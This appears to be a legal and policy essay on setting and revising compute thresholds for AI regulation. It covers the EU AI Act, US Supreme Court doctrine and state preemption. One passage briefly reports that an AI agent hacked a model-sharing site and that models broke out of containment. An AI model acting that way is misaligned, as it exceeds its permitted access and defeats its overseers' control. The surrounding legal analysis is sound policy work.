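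A sunset date is supposed to force legislators to review a law, but they may let it lapse instead. The statute behind the computer export limits expired in 1994 and again in 2001. Both times, presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency, so the expiry neither ended the limits nor made Congress revise them. What happens if no one acts matters more than the date. Congress got its hazardous waste rules on time in 1986 because stricter requirements would otherwise have taken effect automatically.

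An AI law could use a default in the same way. The statute would print a number for each of the next five years, and the agency could replace any of them if it published evidence and met a legal test. If the agency did nothing, the number would still change each year as scheduled. Developers could therefore plan years ahead. The scheduled numbers would sometimes be wrong, but a number that never changes is certain to be wrong.

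### Why the EU's threshold is still 10^25

The EU has given its regulator an unusually direct power to update the threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act (a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law) when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament or the Council can then block the change within three months, extendable to six. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise says that the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary".

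Updating the number to reflect the state of the art would probably mean raising it. The article gives two examples of reasons to update, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but one is a reason to raise the number and the other a reason to lower it. The Act doesn't say when the Commission must review the number. The Commission says it must review the list of high-risk uses of AI, which it can also amend, every year.

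Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government called for a new threshold in a document dated January 20, 2025. It wanted the change made before the duties for general-purpose models began on August 2. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Germany had joined France by July, and that both governments wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. The French company Mistral had two models above 10^25 on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and none above 10^26, so a tenfold increase would have put all its listed models below the threshold. This benefit to Mistral doesn't make the argument for a higher threshold wrong, since Erben and colleagues recommended the same figure on other grounds.

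Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer way to do this. The Commission said it would brief member states in September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws, and the package it proposed in November did not include the threshold. The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained to Euronews (2025) that the proposal had missed the chance to raise an "outdated" threshold.

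*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission document from February 2026 lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission put off other tasks, including the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, as Bertuzzi (2026) also reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. This order is a little worrying. If the Commission raises the threshold, designation is its main tool for reaching dangerous models that fall below it, so the criteria should be ready first. In April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold.

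Events since then have made a higher threshold harder to defend politically. Stan reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models broke out of containment. Its scientific panel, appointed in June, met on November 23 and discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The threshold is not among the topics listed there, nor is it in the summary of that month's meeting of member states' representatives in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

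As of early December 2026, the threshold is therefore still the one negotiators agreed on in December 2023. If g has been 3 since then, a developer can now get from 10^25 FLOP what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 at the time, over five times the compute of the largest models then known. If the threshold were raised to 10^26, some models equivalent to a 2023 run of nearly 2.7 × 10^27 would not be covered. This may be acceptable for a law about the most advanced models, because those models have become more capable too. But measured in 2023 compute, the threshold would have risen 27-fold without a vote, which is a problem for anyone who hoped the Act would cover a fixed level of danger.

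The Commission does face a practical deadline. Developers who put models on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. With the threshold at 10^25, the rules for systemic risk would then apply in full to models such as the original GPT-4, if their developers still offer them. At 10^26, nearly all of these older models would be exempt from these rules. For a new number to take effect by August 2, 2027, the Commission would have to adopt it by about the start of May, or by February if Parliament or the Council asks for extra time.

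## Defending the number in court

An agency that changes a threshold may have to persuade a judge that it had the power to do so. EPA failed to persuade the Supreme Court in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the 2014 case that ended most of the Tailoring Rule. The Court's reasoning matters more for AI laws than the result, because an agency with a differently worded statute might have won.

### How the Court reached its ruling

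EPA argued that it had no choice about covering greenhouse gases. The Clean Air Act requires permits for large emitters of "any air pollutant", and the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, rejected this argument first. He reasoned that the 2007 ruling concerned the Act's general definition, and that EPA had for decades given the same words narrower meanings elsewhere in the Act. In a program for reducing haze, for example, it counted only pollutants that affect visibility. It had also kept steam and oxygen out of the permit programs, so it could have kept greenhouse gases out too.

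The Court then asked whether EPA could choose to include greenhouse gases. Courts still followed Chevron in 2014, so EPA needed only a reasonable reading of an unclear phrase. The Court found its reading unreasonable, partly because Congress had designed the programs for a fairly small number of large plants, and EPA's own forecasts showed that including greenhouse gases would overwhelm the programs. EPA was also claiming power over millions of small buildings and businesses under an old statute that didn't clearly grant it. The Court found it especially strange that EPA wanted this power while insisting that using it would make the programs unrecognizable to the Congress that created them.

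Finally, EPA argued that its higher limits made its reading reasonable. The Court replied that agencies have discretion only where a statute is silent or unclear, and that it could hardly imagine a clearer term than a number. The Court added that when EPA found it had to rewrite the number, the agency should have realized it had misread the words around it.

An agency with an outdated compute threshold could also start with the words around the number. It can't read 10^26 as 10^27, but a word such as "trained" leaves some room for interpretation, because somebody has to decide which computing counts as training.

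EPA couldn't solve its problem by choosing not to enforce the permit requirement against small owners, because private citizens could still have sued them. The Court accepted that an agency short of money can set priorities, but the Tailoring Rule went further and declared lawful what Congress had prohibited. In the Court's words, an agency "may change its own conduct, but it cannot change the law". The problem would be smaller in California, where only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53 and could ignore a harmless model that crossed 10^26 operations. But a developer that filed nothing would still be breaking the law, and the next attorney general might be stricter.

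The Court let EPA keep its controls on greenhouse gases from "anyway" sources, the plants that needed a permit anyway because of other pollutants. For these plants, the Act requires the best available control technology for "each pollutant subject to regulation", which is much more specific than "any air pollutant". The practical effect was also modest, since EPA was asking somewhat more of plants it already regulated. An AI agency might likewise find it easier to defend a new testing duty for developers already above its threshold than a new threshold that covers more developers.

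### The dissents, and the case for EPA

The U.S. Supreme Court split five to four on the permit triggers in *UARG v EPA*. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the minority, agreed that 250 tons was far too low for greenhouse gases and that the Act needed an unwritten exception. He compared the Act to a parking ordinance that fines anyone who stays more than two hours, which nobody would apply to a driver trapped by a parade. But the majority in effect read "any air pollutant" to exclude pollutants that are unmanageable at 250 tons, while Breyer would have read "any source" to exclude sources too small to regulate sensibly.

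Breyer argued from the number's purpose. A 1977 Senate report explained that the program suited new power plants and steel mills but could be unreasonable for a new heating plant at a junior college. An exception for small sources would have served that purpose, whereas the majority's exception lets a plant emit unlimited greenhouse gases without a permit if it emits little else. The majority answered that the term "air pollutant" had always been flexible, unlike the number, and that it shuddered at what a power to rewrite clear numbers would do to democratic government.

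The Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* describes a choice between two exceptions, the majority's for greenhouse gases and Breyer's for small sources. Both add words that Congress didn't write. Breyer's seems closer to what Congress wanted, since EPA's 100,000-ton limit covered plants of roughly the same size as the old limit did for other pollutants. But the majority has the better argument about who should decide, because excluding a gas is a single decision, while excluding small sources requires someone to choose a number and keep revising it, as EPA planned to do for years.

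The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* made the government's main reply to the critics. It argued that even if requiring permits immediately for every source above the limits was absurd, that didn't justify excluding all of them permanently. This is a good policy argument, but it doesn't explain where EPA got the power to choose a number in the meantime. Not all academic lawyers sided with EPA. The Court's majority quoted a brief by administrative law professors, who argued that the 2007 ruling did not make greenhouse gases air pollutants for every purpose.

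Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have ended the controls on "anyway" sources too. A permitting office must choose the best control technology by weighing each option's benefits against its side effects, such as more smog. Alito argued that nobody could do this for greenhouse gases, because no office can calculate how much one plant's emissions add to floods or heat waves.

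### When an agency may make exceptions

EPA acknowledged limits on the doctrines it relied on in the Tailoring Rule. An agency that avoids an absurd result must still stay as close as it can to what Congress intended, and one that claims administrative necessity may depart from the statute only as far as it must to do its job. EPA could not say how close to the statutory thresholds it would eventually get, which weakened its claim to be moving towards them one step at a time.

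EPA should have expected trouble, because it had lost a similar case in 1979. In *Alabama Power*, the D.C. Circuit reviewed an exemption for sources emitting less than 50 tons a year after controls. EPA had estimated that reviewing about 2,400 applications from these sources would cost far more than the small reduction in pollution was worth. The court held that the Act gave EPA no broad power to exempt sources on cost-effectiveness grounds. It recognized two narrower grounds: the amounts were too trivial to matter (*de minimis*), or administrative necessity compelled the exemption.

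Both grounds are hard to establish. An agency that pleads necessity before it has tried to do the job has an especially heavy burden, because it is asking the court to trust a forecast. An agency that pleads triviality has to show that regulation would achieve practically nothing, and high costs don't help its case. Oren's *Detail and Delegation* (1990) pointed out that the court's test treats a rule with $10 of benefits and $100 of costs the same as one with $10 of benefits and $5 of costs. Oren understood the judges' concern that an agency free to weigh costs and benefits could rewrite any statute, but concluded that the triviality exemption gave EPA little flexibility.

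The test explains why the Supreme Court told EPA to find better grounds for its 75,000-ton level for "anyway" sources. EPA had said that it had not found this amount to be trivial, and that a trivial amount might be "well below" it.

An AI agency would face the same difficulty. Suppose a statute covers every model above 10^25 FLOP, and an agency with 40 staff exempts everything below 2 × 10^25. To defend the exemption as trivial, the agency would have to show that examining the exempt models would reveal almost nothing useful, which is difficult when nobody has examined them. The judges in the farm-emissions case threw out EPA's exemption partly because the reports had some use. To defend the exemption as necessary, the agency would have to show that less burdensome methods, such as a standard form or sample audits, wouldn't work either.

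Oren's broader criticism of *Alabama Power* is the best scholarly argument for giving agencies more room, although it predates the Tailoring Rule by 20 years. Oren thought the Act was unclear about whether to count emissions before or after a plant's filters, and that the judges had chosen the answer they thought sensible, in effect weighing costs and benefits themselves while forbidding EPA to do so. An agency can revise such a choice as it learns, but a court's reading of a statute normally stays fixed. The ruling kept EPA from counting emissions one way to decide who needed control technology and another way to decide who needed an expensive air study, which it might otherwise have tried.

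### The rulings since 2022

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court first used the term "major questions doctrine" in a majority opinion. EPA clearly had power to limit emissions from power plants, but its 2015 limits assumed that utilities would shift production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held that EPA needed clearer authority from Congress to make such a large change. An agency can therefore have clear power to set a number and still lose because of how it arrived at that number.

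Raising a compute threshold is unlikely to cause this problem, because it reduces the agency's reach. Lowering one could, if the new number covered much of the software industry. Replacing compute with another measure is the riskiest of the three. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical federal licensing law that lets an agency set and update the "technical conditions" for covered models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test after someone invents a system that needs little compute. Even with that broad wording, a court inclined against regulation might decide that Congress had not clearly authorized the new test. Justice Elena Kagan took the opposite view in her *West Virginia* dissent, arguing that Congress writes broadly because it can't foresee what will change.

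*Loper Bright* (2024) ended Chevron deference. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's reading counts only as far as it persuades them. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a law on the efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010, the Department of Energy defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute unclear and deferred to the department. Today, a court would pick whichever of the two definitions better fit the statute, unless it found that Congress had left the definition to the department.

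Under the ruling, when Congress expressly tells an agency to define a term, judges still check that the agency stayed within its power and gave sensible reasons, but they don't replace its definition with their own. An agency with an express power to change a compute threshold can therefore raise or lower it much as before. Without that power, an agency is more open to legal challenge. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of a federal law covering any model that performs like one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as California's bill did in May 2024. If the law didn't authorize an agency to set the equivalent amount of compute each year, developers could challenge every figure the agency published.

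Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can hand power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935, but some justices want a stricter test. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six justices kept the existing one. Telephone companies pay fees towards service for rural and poor customers, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the rate every quarter. The statute tells it to collect enough to pay for the program. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap, and the Court disagreed.

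An adjustable compute threshold therefore needs no numerical ceiling or floor to be constitutional, but it does need a purpose that a judge can apply. The Court expects a statute to give more guidance when it grants an agency more power, so a law that requires a license for every large AI model would need more guidance than one that requires only a short notice.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the others thought an ordinary reading was enough. The ruling makes it riskier to base a compute threshold on an old, general statute. President Biden's 2023 order based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which doesn't mention AI.

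### Courts in the European Union

Under the EU's treaties, a law can let the Commission change only the law's non-essential parts, and the law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. The AI Act gave the Commission the power to change the 10^25 compute threshold for five years from August 1, 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. Raising the threshold to 10^26 seems legally safe, because Article 51(3) expressly allows changes to the thresholds. The Commission would have more trouble replacing compute with a company's revenue, because the article doesn't mention revenue and the choice is arguably a political one for Parliament and the Council.

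EU judges generally leave technical judgments to the Commission unless it has made an obvious error, but they do check its work. In 2022, the General Court, which hears most of these challenges first, annulled a delegated act that classified certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The expert committee behind it had not considered everything relevant when assessing how much dust had built up in the lungs of test animals. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. A new compute threshold based on a careless estimate could be annulled for a similar reason.

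The method of counting may be easier to challenge in court than the number. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission had set its method for counting their users in the fee decisions, when it should have used a delegated act. Its rules for counting training compute under the AI Act are in non-binding guidelines. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations only because the guidelines include synthetic data could make a similar argument, although the two laws are worded differently and the argument might fail.

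A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notice, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has two months to go to court. No ruling on this part of the AI Act is available, but the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, also lets companies rebut a presumption based on numbers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that it was above the market-value threshold mainly because of its business in China. The General Court rejected that argument in July 2024. A general argument that the number measures the wrong thing seems unlikely to succeed, and a developer would do better to show test results well below those of the leading models.

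In September 2025, the retailer Zalando lost a case over whether it exceeded the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users. It had counted only the roughly 31 million customers who dealt with outside sellers on its site. Zalando couldn't reliably separate those customers from the rest, so the court allowed the Commission to count all 83 million. The case is probably a reason for AI developers to itemize their compute, since the Commission might count all of it if they can't show which runs were failed experiments.

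No one can now challenge the 10^25 threshold directly, because the two-month deadline for suing over the AI Act passed in 2024. A developer contesting a decision based on the threshold, such as a fine, can still argue that the threshold is unlawful. It could also sue over a delegated act that lowered the number and brought its model under the stricter rules. Hardly any company would have reason to sue over an increase, and a campaign group would struggle to show that it had the right to sue, so the most likely challenger would be a member state or the European Parliament.

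### Threats to the state laws

The American rulings on Chevron, major questions and delegation concern federal agencies, so they don't threaten the thresholds that legislators in California and New York wrote into statutes. The main threat to those thresholds is preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

So far, the federal government has tried to preempt state AI laws without a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where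 they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can preempt state law this way.

The group is right about the president, since an order by itself can't cancel a state statute. The FTC's theory is a closer question, because federal regulations can preempt state law if Congress has given the agency enough power. But a policy statement isn't a regulation, and after *Loper Bright* judges wouldn't have to defer to the FTC's reading. Pressure can still work without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it.

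Congress could preempt state laws much more securely. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas include most of what SB 53 requires of developers. If the bar applied to existing laws, California's 10^26 threshold would remain in law but trigger very little.

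In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten along these lines before Democrats take over the House in January. Thresholds would make it hard for a judge to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require only a short notice from developers above 10^25 operations, while the federal law requires audits above 10^26. The state law would then cover more models but require less for each one. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring that laws be compared duty by duty, or by naming an official to decide.

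Companies could also bring constitutional challenges. The argument that California is regulating the whole country's AI industry looks weak since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. A free-speech challenge has better prospects. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle content such as hate speech. Developers could argue that having to publish a safety framework likewise forces them to give opinions on a disputed subject. That argument is weaker against duties to report facts, such as an incident or the amount of compute used.

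### Testing three clauses

The hypothetical legislature that set a threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have written it in several ways. Suppose it considered these three clauses for a federal law:

1. "A covered model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations."
2. The same sentence, followed by: "The agency may replace this number by rule to keep the most capable models under the Act. Any new number must cover at least 90% of the general-purpose models that match the best model of a year earlier."
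3. "The agency shall regulate frontier models."

The table shows what the agency could probably do under each clause.

| Clause | Raise the threshold to 4 × 10^25 | Lower it to 10^25 | Add a capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare number | No | No | No |
| Number with a power, a purpose and a coverage test | Yes, if the evidence meets the test | Probably, if it serves the purpose | No |
| "Frontier model" | Uncertain, since judges would decide what the phrase means | More uncertain, because it covers more companies | Possible, but the likeliest to provoke a major questions challenge |

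The bare number is the easiest to defend. Developers can't argue that an agency exceeded its authority in setting it, because Congress chose it, and courts rarely strike down economic legislation for drawing a line in a debatable place. Under *Utility Air Regulatory Group*, the agency can't then change the number. The word "trained" still leaves some uncertainty about which computation counts. A model twice the size of the hypothetical one in the earlier comparison of counting rules would total 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's list, above this threshold, and 1.8 × 10^25 under Erben and colleagues', below it. Judges will decide which list applies if the statute neither settles the question nor authorizes the agency to choose.

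In the second clause, Congress gives the agency the explicit power that EPA lacked, as *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia* require, and a purpose to guide its use, as the nondelegation doctrine requires. Judges can also check the threshold the agency sets. Suppose 20 models match the best model of a year earlier, and 18 of them used more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold at that level covers exactly 90% and passes. If only 13 used more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold there covers 65% and fails, even if the agency is short of staff.

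Like the test for the Toxics Release Inventory, this coverage test restricts increases in the threshold but not decreases. Only the stated purpose stops the agency from lowering the number too far, and developers would have a strong case that a threshold of 10^23 covers more than "the most capable models". For a firmer limit, a drafter could also require the agency to show that a lower number would add models relevant to that purpose.

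The third clause looks the most flexible but gives the agency the least certainty. Judges would probably start from the ordinary meaning of "frontier", which suggests the most advanced models of the day, so a fixed number that still covered three-year-old models could fail. Adding "as the agency defines the term" would solve much of the *Loper Bright* problem, but it would not settle how far Congress meant the power to go. If the law imposed heavy duties, opponents would invoke both the major questions and nondelegation doctrines. Developers facing fines could also argue that the phrase alone didn't tell them whether the law covered them.

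### The record, and what a power over the number can't do

Even an agency with a clear power has to give reasons for its number. Federal judges set aside rules that ignore important evidence or don't explain the choice. An agency using the second clause should publish the following before it changes the threshold:

- A list of known models on both sides of the threshold, with the compute estimate for each and its margin of error. The agency should show what several other numbers would cover, as EPA did when it compared four limits for its reporting program.
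- The tests it used to decide which models match last year's best, and how the result changes if it drops any one of them.
- Evidence that compute still goes with capability, such as scores for models just above and just below the new number.
- For any model it proposes to release from the law, what supervision would have achieved. Costs and staff shortages belong in a separate part of the explanation, and can justify the number only if the statute allows the agency to consider them.
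- Answers to the main objections from the public, and the date of the data.

*Legal Considerations* estimates that the usual process of publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final rule lasts from several months to several years. White House review typically adds several months for important rules. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did with a waiting period for chip export rules in October 2023, but every skipped step gives challengers another argument. A statute can also set shorter periods.

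A statute should also limit when people can sue. The Clean Air Act generally gives challengers 60 days. Without such a limit, *Corner Post* (2024) lets a company sue within six years of the day a federal rule first harms it, so a developer founded in 2030 could challenge a threshold set in 2027. The statute could also restore the old number whenever a court strikes down a new one, so that a lost case wouldn't leave the law without a threshold. The final version of California's SB 1047 had a similar clause, which kept the original threshold in force if the agency adopted no new one by 2027.

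Good evidence doesn't expand the agency's legal power. Suppose that in 2029 a new method lets developers turn an ordinary model into a dangerous one with a total of only 10^24 FLOP. Under the second clause, the agency could lower the threshold to 10^24 and cover many harmless models, or keep the current threshold and miss the dangerous ones. It could not cover only models made with the new method, or count the compute a model uses when it answers. It also could not lower the threshold and then exempt the harmless models, because *Alabama Power* allows exemptions only for trivial cases or real necessity.

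The legislature would have to grant a second power in equally plain words. It could let the agency cover a model below the threshold if named tests show it has dangerous abilities, and let the agency replace those tests as they become outdated. Developers would rightly object that this would make the law less predictable. If the agency could require only a notice and a basic set of safety tests for these models, a mistake would do less harm, and it would be harder to argue that the agency had claimed vast power over the economy.
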